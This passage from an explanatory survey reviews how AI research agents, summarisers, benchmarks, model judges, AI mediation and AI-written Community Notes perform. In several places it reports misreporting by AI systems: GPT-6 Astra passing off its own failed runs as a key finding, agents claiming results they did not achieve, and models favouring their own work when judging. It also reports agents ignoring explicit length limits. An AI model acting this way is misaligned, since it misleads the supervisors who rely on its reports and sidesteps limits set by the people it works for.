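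The jump from 32% to 70% is good evidence that searching and revising help, because the underlying model stayed the same. GPT-4o alone invented 78 to 90% of its references, while OpenScholar's were about as accurate as the experts'. The comparison with people is harder to interpret because the experts wrote less. Their answers averaged 424 words, while those from the two versions of OpenScholar averaged 706 and 1,447, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot 'outperforms PhDs on literature reviews'*. The paper attributes the preference mainly to greater breadth and depth, which a human writer with more time and a higher word limit might also have supplied.

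A judge's preference for an answer also doesn't show that the answer is correct. A judge who has not reviewed the studies may notice that an answer covers more topics but miss that it overstates the evidence on one of them. Nature Asia (2026) reports that OpenScholar's developers say such systems cannot fully automate synthesizing the literature.

### Summaries that claim more than the study

Models can overstate findings even when summarising a single paper. In one trial, a weekly dose of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on their body mass index. Llama 3.3 summarised the drug as an effective and safe treatment for such patients. It left out the dose, the 26 weeks, the placebo and the lack of effect on body mass index, and added the statement about safety. Models narrowed claims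 much less often. A summary narrows a claim if, for example, the paper concludes that exercise improves sleep but the summary states only that it improved sleep among the participants.

Peters and Chin-Yee measured the problem in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), using 4,900 summaries by ten models. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category without a number or a word like "some", used the present tense for a result, or recommended an action. All ten models summarised the same 100 medical abstracts. The table shows how many texts contained a broad conclusion, first after a simple request for a summary and then after a request that also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies:

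| Text | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 2 | 19% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| Llama 2 70B | 51% | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made the claims broader in every model that received both requests except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why. Reducing the randomness of a model's output to its minimum cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. They also report that newer models tended to make more broad claims. This is true within the Llama and Claude families, but ChatGPT-4.5 made fewer than GPT-4 Turbo or ChatGPT-4o.

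Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models with humans, using 100 medical articles that experts had already summarised for NEJM Journal Watch, a publication for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the GPT-4 models and DeepSeek as for the experts. The difference in frequency is smaller than the difference in odds, so if 20% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, for example, 55% of the models' summaries would. Journal Watch is a demanding comparison, and Peters and Chin-Yee point out that university press offices, which have reasons to exaggerate, might do worse than these experts.

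Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that what counts as a mistake depends on the summary's purpose. The examples partly support this. One abstract said that weight-loss surgery "was associated with" fewer cancers among adults with obesity, and DeepSeek wrote "is associated with". Peters and Chin-Yee counted that as a broader claim, but it would mislead few readers. They measured the change in wording and did not check whether the evidence justified the broader version. The dulaglutide summary is a more serious error because it left out facts that a doctor would need.

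There is less evidence on newer models, and it covers how they rate claims rather than how they summarise them. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 192 laypeople, 240 people with advanced degrees, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 to rate how widely 18 research conclusions applied, on a five-point scale. For unqualified statements such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", biomedical researchers' ratings were 0.48 points below laypeople's, while ChatGPT-5's were 0.25 above and DeepSeek's 0.53 above. When asked to choose the best wording for a finding about a treatment, only 6% of people chose the unqualified "is an effective treatment", but ChatGPT-5 chose it 52% of the time. DeepSeek usually chose "this study suggests", as most people did.

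Limited access to full papers may add to the problem. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields a model judged a paper's main result stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section, where researchers tend to put their doubts. The study used one model and journals from one publisher. If the pattern is general, an agent that can't get past a paywall will start from an overconfident version of the evidence, even if it summarises every abstract faithfully.

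## Writing research reports: process, benchmarks and professional standards

A medical reviewer's conclusion can fit in a paragraph and be checked against Cochrane's published review. Most people who use a research agent want a longer report, such as one on a market, a policy or a technical choice, and there is no correct version to compare it with. To get around this, some researchers ask questions with exact answers, and others measure how much of a subject a report covers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, gave models some of the tasks its own employees do and graded the results by the standard it expects of them.

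### From the question to the finished report

An agent given the question about phone bans first writes a plan that divides the subject into parts, perhaps test scores, behaviour, bullying and cost. For each part it writes search queries, looks through the titles and extracts in the results, opens some of the pages and takes notes. If the notes leave gaps, it may search again. Then it drafts the text and adds references. Some systems divide up the work. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that LongCat-DeepResearch, from the Chinese company Meituan, makes a plan, researches each section independently and then edits the sections together.

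Mistakes made early in this sequence are hard to see in the finished report. If the plan leaves out bullying, no later search will cover it. Every sentence in the report can then be true and properly referenced, and the parent still won't learn that part of the subject is missing. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking a report's facts can reveal unsupported statements but cannot penalise omissions.

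Agents also stop too soon. A team based mainly at Princeton gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars for model calls and computing. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that both runs ended hours before the deadline with less than half of the model-call budget spent, although the agents could monitor their spending and were encouraged to use the full budget. They had dropped their most ambitious ideas within the first day, based on poor or artificial data. These agents were running experiments, which cost more than web searches, but an agent that reads two articles on phone bans and then starts writing is also stopping too soon.

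The agent faces the problems described earlier when it chooses what to read, such as favouring a page that echoes the question or mistaking copies for confirmation. Reading is hardest when the relevant facts are spread across several documents. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, gives models projects that represent several weeks of office work, with thousands of files such as emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable results. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that can be found only by combining several sources. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on just 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model passed more than half of the criteria.

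The draft can still go wrong after all this, because the agent has to decide what the evidence shows overall and what to put first. The agent may also state a finding more broadly than the study did, as models often do when they summarise research papers.

### DeepSynth: questions with answers that a program can check

Paul, Murphy and colleagues (2026) wrote 120 questions for *A Benchmark for Deep Information Synthesis* whose answers do not appear on any single page. One question is which countries outside ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, sent at least 95% as many visitors to Singapore in 2023 as in 2019, and whether those visitors came mainly for business or tourism. To answer, an agent has to identify ASEAN's members, find arrivals for both years, compare them and look up the reasons for travel.

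Sixteen experts built the DeepSynth benchmark, starting from official data. They proposed 223 sources, such as figures on air quality and pneumonia deaths in different parts of the UK, and wrote down what each might show. They then did the analysis themselves and discarded ideas that had no stable, checkable answer. A second person independently answered each remaining question, and Paul and colleagues kept it only if the two answers were identical. A typical question involves four web pages and seven or eight steps, and took about five and a half hours to create.

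The agent must give its answer as a set of labelled values, for example a country and its main reason for travel. F1 combines precision and recall as it did for the medical conclusions, but both now simply count correct values. If the correct answer has five values and an agent gives eight, two of them right, its precision is 25%, its recall 40% and its F1 31%. The strictest score counts only answers in which everything is right. The most lenient uses a model judge, which accepts different wording and small numerical differences. These are some of the launch results, as percentages:

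| System | F1 | Entirely correct | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, from memory | 3.29 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1, from memory | 3.46 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 6.25 | 0 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, from memory | 8.70 | 6.25 | 6.67 |
| GPT-4.1 with OWL, a research framework | 5.41 | 1.67 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5 with smolagents, another framework | 6.42 | 1.67 | 2.5 |
| o3-deep-research | 8.97 | 2.50 | 17.5 |

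Web search and the ability to run code raised o3's F1 from 3.29 to 8.97, the best in the test, but it still found only about one correct value in ten and answered three of the 120 questions perfectly. The share of perfect answers reported for GPT-5.2 Pro, 6.25%, looks wrong because it would equal seven and a half questions. Paul and colleagues report that agents often failed to navigate to the right data or combine it properly, and did much worse on regions with fewer well-known sources, such as Africa.

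The ranking of the systems depends on which score is used. GPT-4.1 with OWL has a lower F1 than GPT-5.2 Pro, but its score from the model judge is almost twice as high. F1 partly measures whether an agent gives numbers and labels in exactly the right form, while an analyst's manager would forgive a rounding difference. Even with the more lenient model judge, the best agent scored only 17.5%.

DeepSynth has no human score. The matching answers show that people can solve the questions, but not how often they succeed, because Paul and colleagues removed any question on which the second person disagreed. The results cover only models available up to February 2026, which excludes GPT-6, Claude Fable and Gemini 4, so 8.97 measures how hard the questions were at launch and is a poor guide to what the best agents can do now.

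### DRBench Pro: how much of the subject a report covers

A report on a broad subject has no single right answer, but a judge can still check how much of the subject it covers. Huang and colleagues used Wikipedia to define the subject. They chose two articles in each of 24 fields and followed links three steps out from each, which gave a tree of about 1,500 articles per starting article. Claude Opus 4.8 decided which links to keep. It then chose groups of ten related branches, wrote a research question for each group and turned each link into a criterion, such as whether the report explains how one person or institution relates to another. The benchmark has 144 questions with about 306 criteria each, and the agents see only the question.

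The structure matters because two reports can meet the same number of criteria in different ways. One might touch on all ten branches, and another might follow three of them in detail and ignore the rest. DRBench Pro gives separate scores for the two qualities:

- Breadth is the average coverage of the ten branches, each with equal weight. If a report skips a link but covers more distant ones on the same branch, it gets part of the credit.
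- Depth measures how far the report follows chains of related facts. The branches that it develops best count most, and a gap in the middle of a chain reduces the credit for whatever lies beyond it.

The overall score for a question is the geometric mean of the two:

overall coverage = √(breadth × depth)

This lowers the overall score of lopsided reports. A report with 25% for breadth and 64% for depth gets 40% overall, while one with 44.5% for both gets 44.5%, although their ordinary averages are equal. The benchmark calculates an overall score for each question and then averages those scores, so the overall figures below differ slightly from what the average breadth and depth would give. Claude Opus 5, for example, scores 57.04% rather than 57.3%.

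| Agent | Overall | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.0% | 53.1% | 61.9% |
| Grok 4.5 | 51.0% | 49.1% | 53.7% |
| o3 Deep Research | 49.5% | 45.8% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3.8 Max, searching a copy of Wikipedia | 47.9% | 46.6% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.8% | 43.1% | 54.0% |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 46.1% | 40.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.5% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
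| Qwen3.8 Max, searching the web | 36.5% | 31.1% | 44.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B, searching a copy of Wikipedia | 32.0% | 30.4% | 34.8% |

The other seven agents scored between 35% and 45%. They were Qwen Deep Research, Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro, MiniMax M3, GLM 5.2, Qwen3.7 Plus and two versions of DeepSeek V4. Huang and colleagues published in October 2026 but did not test GPT-6, Claude Fable, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4.

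All 16 agents scored higher for depth than for breadth, partly because the formula lets a report's best branches dominate its depth score. But differences in depth do not fully explain differences in breadth. Perplexity's dedicated research product went deeper than its ordinary reasoning model but explored slightly fewer directions, so a longer investigation does not necessarily cover more of the subject.

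Qwen3.8 Max scored more than 11 points higher overall when it searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia instead of the web. Huang and colleagues treat the two set-ups as different patterns of exploration. A simpler explanation may account for much of the gain. The criteria came from Wikipedia, so an agent confined to Wikipedia searches only the source they were drawn from.

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the questions and criteria, and Claude Opus 5 came first. To check whether Claude Opus 5 had benefited from being tested on another Claude model's work, Huang and colleagues had Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, rebuild ten of the cases, and compared four agents on both versions. Claude Opus 5 still came first, but its lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. Ten cases are too few to rule out that some of its advantage comes from the way Claude models divide up a subject.

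No person took this test either, so Claude's 57% is hard to interpret. A historian writing a report on the temperance movement would deliberately leave out many of the 300 connections, and readers might prefer that. Three experts rated 72 of the agents' reports from 1 to 10, and their rankings of reports on the same question correlated with the overall score at 0.83, compared with 0.60 for a plain count of criteria met. The score is therefore a reasonable way to rank agents, but 57% does not mean that Claude's reports are 57% as good as an expert's.

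### References that do not support the sentence

Coverage scores don't measure whether a report's references support its claims. An agent might write that phone bans raise test scores by two weeks of learning and link to the Harvard team's study. The link works, but the study's estimate was one to two weeks, which supports only a weaker claim. Worse errors include citing a page that doesn't contain the claim or a publication that doesn't exist. A reader can find all of these errors by opening the links, but people want a report with eighty references mainly because they don't have time to open that many sources themselves.

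In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, for which journalists at 22 public broadcasters rated about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, in 31% of the answers and major inaccuracies in 20%. Gemini had at least one significant problem in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing. The companies have since replaced the underlying models, and these were short answers for the general public, so the rates for a current research agent may be quite different.

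More recent scores suggest that the quality of evidence still varies widely between products. Wu and colleagues collected reports from nine research systems on the same 40 questions and had a model judge score them for, among other things, the quality of their sources and how well those sources supported the claims. ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-6 scored 86 out of 100 for evidence, Claude Research with Opus 5 scored 70, and Gemini Deep Research with Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 46. Qwen Deep Research came last with 40. However, the same study found that model judges agree with people least when comparing evidence.

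### Epoch's employee standard

In October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, each model received about the same context as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

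The rubrics listed what Epoch would require from a staff member, so a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, averaging 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that if a person had submitted any of this work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

Models that score 65% may have met the easier criteria and failed the harder ones, so the score doesn't mean that they are two-thirds of the way to doing the job. In research design, for example, models could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn them into experiments somebody could run. GPT-6 Astra carried out one pilot experiment with too low a limit on answer length, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, which a supervisor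 who read only the write-up might have believed.

Arithmetic also helps explain the gap between a good average and an acceptable report. Suppose a task has 20 criteria and an agent has a 90% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Its average score is 90%, but it meets all 20 in only 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of attempts. In practice, failures tend to occur together, so the real figure would be higher. Still, this is how Claude Fable 5 could lead AA-Briefcase yet complete only 3% of the tasks.

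Models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that required broader judgment. Open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still put too much information in its chart, while one of Epoch's designers made a simple one. But Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The test therefore selects for work that models can't yet do, and models would do better on average across everything Epoch's staff do.

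Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six newer models Epoch tested in November met the employee standard on any task. Epoch's graders marked the work by hand. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the index that Epoch compiles from many benchmarks. Anthropic's flagship had scored 65% in October, so 82% is a big improvement in under a month if the two rounds are comparable. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor when they analysed a data centre.

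In the November research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. The last problem hurts readers most. A report on phone bans could describe every study accurately but give one Florida district's attendance figures as much space as the near-zero national average. A parent reading it would then have to do the synthesis themselves. Relying on a first attempt makes this worse, because writers often discover their main point only after finishing a draft.

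Of the tests that use full-length professional work, Epoch's is the most informative about reports, but its human baseline is a standard rather than people's measured scores. An employee's first draft might also fall short of 100%, and employees can ask a colleague what the customer wants before they start. The standard also reflects one organisation's taste, and a company that needs a rough overview quickly might accept work that Epoch would send back.

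### Other comparisons with professionals

The Princeton-based team used a tougher comparison, asking the researchers who had written the two unpublished papers to review the agents' papers on the same questions. The reviewers firmly rejected both of the agents' papers, though they found some of the proposed directions impressive. The agents abandoned those directions quickly, did not return to them when later work led nowhere, and ignored explicit limits on the length of the paper. AI as Normal Technology acknowledges that the reviewers knew a machine had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a small sample. But the reviewers had spent months on the same questions, so they were unusually well placed to notice when a plausible result lacked substance.

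Epoch ran a related test in which success was easier to measure. It asked agents to discover a new training method that would match the gains from one in a recent paper, which the models had never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempts achieved 15% of those gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Its subtitle is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", a warning to anyone who relies on an agent's own account of its results.

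The Remote Labor Index makes a larger comparison, using freelance projects. People compare an agent's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same project, and count the project as automated if the agent's version is at least as good. When the index first appeared, the best agent managed this for 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. The report benchmarks lack this kind of baseline from paid human work. But many of the index's projects involve architecture, animation, audio or graphic design, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent writes poor reports.

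### Why model judges mislead

Marking reports by hand is slow, and a benchmark like DRBench Pro, with 44,102 criteria and 16 agents, would require hundreds of thousands of human decisions. Most benchmarks therefore use a language model as the judge. Scoring reports one at a time can give different results from comparing them in pairs.

One question in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, CompareDR, asks for an assessment of Japan's market for elderly consumers up to 2050. One report estimates total demand under several assumptions. Another divides the elderly into groups, such as people who live alone and active retirees, and discusses what each would buy. Both can get full marks for answering the question, so scoring them separately may not reveal which is more useful. Comparing them directly can, but it won't show whether either is good enough to rely on. In CompareDR, a judge does both, scoring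 each report on fixed criteria and then comparing reports in pairs on their reasoning, synthesis and readability.

To test the methods, the researchers took 40 reports and had a model revise each one in three ways, to make it better, make it worse or leave its quality the same. People confirmed the direction of 119 revisions. The judge then scored the original and the revised version, and the researchers checked whether the scores moved the right way:

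| Revision | Recognised by separate scoring | Recognised by the combined method |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 6 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Worse | 14 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Same quality | 29 of 39 | 26 of 39 |

Separate scoring missed 34 of the 40 improvements even though it used the same list of qualities. This is probably because a judge that gives marks from 1 to 5 will often give a 4 to both a good report and a slightly better one when it can't see them together. The combined method's advantage was greatest for readability, where it was right 84% of the time and separate scoring 24%, but separate scoring did better on changes to the evidence. The combined method also missed more than half of the reports that had become worse, which is the mistake a developer would most want to avoid. The researchers used these same reports to choose how large a change in score should count, so all of the methods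 would probably do less well on new ones.

The advantage was smaller when Wu and colleagues asked people to choose between pairs of reports from real systems. The combined method agreed with the human choice on 69 of 80 pairs, and separate scoring alone agreed on 62. A judge that read both reports and picked one agreed on 67, so the combined method was not reliably better than asking directly. The combined method also failed to identify any of the seven pairs that people had called a tie, so these results don't show that any of the methods can recognize when two reports are equally good.

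When comparing only the evidence in the two reports, people and the combined method agreed on 47 of the 80 pairs, fewer than for any other quality. Comparing evidence is therefore the weakest part of the system for a reader who wants to know which report to believe. Letting the judge check important claims against their sources did not change its overall agreement with people.

The order of the reports can also affect which one a judge prefers. When the researchers swapped the two reports on 20 of the questions, GPT-5.5 reversed its choice of winner in 6% of comparisons and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 15%. Running every comparison in both orders and averaging the results reduces this problem but doesn't remove differences between judges. GPT-5.5 and a DeepSeek model ranked the research systems identically, while the correlation between GPT-5.5's ranking and Gemini's was only 0.4.

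Model judges are more dependable on narrow questions. In DRBench Pro, the judge decides only whether a report covers a particular relationship. On 3,695 such decisions, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched human-reviewed labels with an average F1 of 0.89. Agreement fell to 0.81 when the judge could also mark a criterion as partly met, so Huang and colleagues count partial coverage as no coverage.

The system rankings need similar care. Claude Opus 5 came first in DRBench Pro but fourth in CompareDR, where it scored 67 out of 100. ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-6 led CompareDR with 83.1, followed by LongCat with 82.6 and Kimi with 78.9. DRBench Pro tested none of these three systems, so the two rankings conflict less than they appear to. But several of CompareDR's creators work for Meituan, which makes LongCat, and the judge, GPT-5.5, comes from the same company as the winner. An outsider could use the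 published reports and criteria to repeat the scoring with another judge.

The bias is more direct when a model judges its own work. In Epoch's November test, models preferred their own output to better work by people. Hong's result resembles the earlier finding that models are more likely to accept wrong answers about medical images if they produced those answers themselves. A developer may therefore gain little by asking an agent to write several drafts and choose the best. If the agent chooses between its own draft and an employee's, the developer could lose the better version.

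Self-review has some use, because the agents in the Princeton-based experiment found many of the faults that the expert reviewers later raised. But the agents responded by adding caveats to their existing findings and continuing unpromising lines of research.

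## Writing summaries that opposing sides accept

When a school consults parents about a phone ban, the parents are the conflicting sources, and they also judge the summary of their views. The summary succeeds if both supporters and opponents endorse it. Researchers have tested models on two tasks of this kind. In one, a model drafts a joint statement for a small group that disagrees about a policy. In the other, it writes a short correction to a social media post, and people with different politics decide whether the correction helps. The model has no assigned position to defend in either task, unlike in a debate.

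### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, described a Google DeepMind system that mediates between people who disagree. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will reach agreement. British participants, usually in groups of five, spent about 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The procedure had six steps:

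1. Each person privately writes an opinion, about 65 words long on average.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member of the group would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the best drafts. The participants then rank these themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
5. Each person privately criticises the winner. The system writes new drafts that take account of the criticisms, and the group ranks those too.
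6. Participants choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The voting rule has to work even when some drafts are nearly identical. Suppose 60% of a group prefer a compromise to its rival, but the compromise has two versions and its supporters split evenly between them. If each person votes for one draft, the rival wins with 40%, against 30% for each version. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) names the Schulze method as the rule in the Habermas Machine. This method uses full rankings, so near-copies don't split the vote.

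Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and randomly choosing one member of each to mediate. The mediators received training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after an adjustment for length. Outside judges also found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how fairly the two summarised the group's opinions. This is a modest advantage over motivated amateurs, who had no round of criticism to learn from. A professional mediator, who can question each side and try again, would be a harder test.

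The criticism round helped. In three further sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because it came last, so the researchers ran another experiment in which the machine received the criticisms for some revisions but not for others. Groups ranked the revisions made with the criticisms above those made without them.

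The groups also ended up less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, so a group that splits 80% to 20% scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average, and in one set of groups the share that was unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change when people only read and rated one another's opinions. But in an exploratory analysis, groups converged similarly in rounds where the human mediator's statement had won, so the procedure may matter more than who writes the statement.

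A final test used 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The machine does not check facts and the participants heard no experts, so these figures show that people converged but are little evidence of whether their shared view was well informed.

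### Later work on AI mediation

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), an essay by Tessler and others, considers where such a system could be used in politics, from online discussion to formal policymaking. It also notes that researchers have done relatively little to test whether language models help people deliberate. Much of the response since 2024 has been arguments about the method and proposals to extend it.

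People may not want to take part in deliberation run by AI. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join one, especially if they were already sceptical of the technology. The study did not show them what an AI mediator could produce, which might have changed some minds. Taking part also takes effort, because participants still have to read, write and come back however fast the model drafts, as *Habermolt* (2026) points out. The paper proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, but any statement reached this way would need separate evidence that the people represented accept it.

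### How Community Notes chooses a note

Community Notes, on the social network X, already applies a test of cross-party approval on a large scale. Volunteers propose short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). In its early days, when it was called Birdwatch, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be helpful, so one political camp could push a note through if enough of its members turned up. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, replaced this rule with a formula that predicts each rating:

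predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful, i_u is how lenient the rater is, and i_n is how helpful the note is after accounting for the other terms. The last term is the rater's viewpoint multiplied by the note's, which is positive when the two match and negative when they clash. A program estimates the viewpoints without labels by finding the values that best fit all the ratings. In practice, these values correspond closely to the political left and right.

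Only i_n determines the note's status. In the version that Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) studied in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, a note counted as helpful if i_n was 0.40 or above and as not helpful if it was −0.08 or below. In an invented example, μ is 0.3, all raters are equally lenient (i_u = 0), and each has a viewpoint of +1 or −1. Nine raters at +1 call note A helpful, and one rater at −1 does not. Five raters from each side rate note B, and four of the five on each side call it helpful.

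For note A, 0.3 + i_n + f_n must equal 1 for the first camp and 0.3 + i_n − f_n must equal 0 for the second, so i_n is 0.2 and f_n is 0.5. For note B, both camps average 0.8, so f_n is 0 and i_n is 0.5.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings | 90% | 80% |
| Result under the old 84% rule | Shown | Not shown |
| Viewpoint of the note (f_n) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Score of the note (i_n) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
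| Result under the new rule | Not shown | Shown |

The real system also pulls the scores of notes with few ratings toward zero. Goyal, Arora and Goel explain in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) that the program subtracts the other terms from each rating, adds up what remains, and divides the sum by the number of ratings plus a constant. If the constant were 2, note B's score would be 5 ÷ 12 = 0.42, which is still high enough. With only five ratings and the same average, its score would be 2.5 ÷ 7 = 0.36, and the note would need more ratings.

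The formula describes only one axis of disagreement, but people who agree about party politics can still disagree about other issues. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) fits the ratings with two axes. Goyal and colleagues are wary of adding more, because a typical rater has scored fewer than 1% of notes and the extra terms may fit noise.

Bertani and colleagues compared about seven months before and after the switch to the new rule in 2022. Contributors' estimated viewpoints became less split into two camps, even though the share of hostile interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%. Other things changed on the platform at the same time, so the new rule may not be the only cause. Independent evaluators rated the later notes higher, but with only 160 notes the difference could be due to chance.

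### Notes written by models

Since September 2025, X has let developers run AI writers that propose Community Notes, while human volunteers still decide which ones appear. Three studies using the public data give different impressions of how well these writers do. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think-tank analysis, covered all notes from September 2025 to March 2026. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covered February to May 2026. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its notes with human ones on the same posts.

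| Study | Notes compared | Model notes shown | Human notes shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | All posts | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues | All posts | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Li and Bakker | Posts the model wrote about | 13.1% | 18.0% |

The choice of posts probably explains much of the difference. AI writers can propose notes only on posts that users have flagged, whereas people can write about any post. On the posts in Li and Bakker's study, human notes appeared twice as often as human notes in general, so the models' lead in the other two studies may be largely due to posts where a note was more likely to succeed.

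Li and Bakker's model had its own disadvantage. When a post had both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first, and across the study human notes received a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the model's. The researchers therefore recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The model's notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. When the same person rated one of each, 71% of the comparisons were ties, the model won 16% and the human won 13%. Raters find the model's notes slightly more helpful, and the raw percentages exaggerate the gap in either direction.

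Speed matters because notes appear 26 hours after the post on average, according to research that Bertani and colleagues cite, while half of a post's reposts happen within about six hours. R Street found that notes waited about as long for a verdict whether models or people wrote them, with medians of 6.0 and 6.3 hours. AI writers have since become quicker to propose notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 X's own AI writer was first on 60% of the posts where another writer also proposed a note, excluding notes it later deleted.

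That one system wrote 41% of all proposed notes in June and 52% of those that X displayed, so its notes were about 1.6 times as likely to appear as everyone else's. It used only 22% of the volunteers' ratings. Miller and colleagues built the system and work for the company that runs it, so they have an interest in the result. The system also deletes its notes that get poor early ratings, so the share of its notes that raters reject isn't comparable with the human share. People still cover posts that the models miss. Of the posts with a displayed note, 30% had notes only from people and 42% had notes only from AI.

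There is less evidence on accuracy. Li and Bakker found that critical ratings used the tag "incorrect" about equally often for the model's notes (24.0%) and for people's (22.6%). Human notes may be hard to beat on accuracy, since Miller and colleagues cite research from 2024, before AI writers arrived, in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. The models cite more conventional sources than people do. Li and Bakker's AI writer linked to Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, compared with 1.6% for people, who linked to X itself in 18.7% of theirs.

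Models are worse at judging whether a post needs a note. Critical raters marked the model's notes as unnecessary 37% of the time, compared with 26% for human notes. R Street describes notes that correctly identified the origin of a meme character or the source of an entertainment clip, even though the posts made no factual claim.

Letting people and a model write together has not worked well so far. In February 2026, X introduced notes that its Grok model drafts and then revises using volunteers' suggestions. De and colleagues found that only 1.8% of these notes reached helpful status. They had a median of 5 raters, compared with 23 for human notes, and most people who rated a first version never rated the second. Scores rose over successive revisions, but this may not show that feedback helped, because a poor rating is what usually triggers a revision, and an unusually low first score would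 tend to be followed by a higher one anyway. The Habermas Machine's experiment with and without criticisms is better evidence that feedback improves a text.

Eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. If those systems share a blind spot, volunteers can reject their bad notes but have to write the missing ones themselves.

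### Whether agreement favours the majority or hides a dispute

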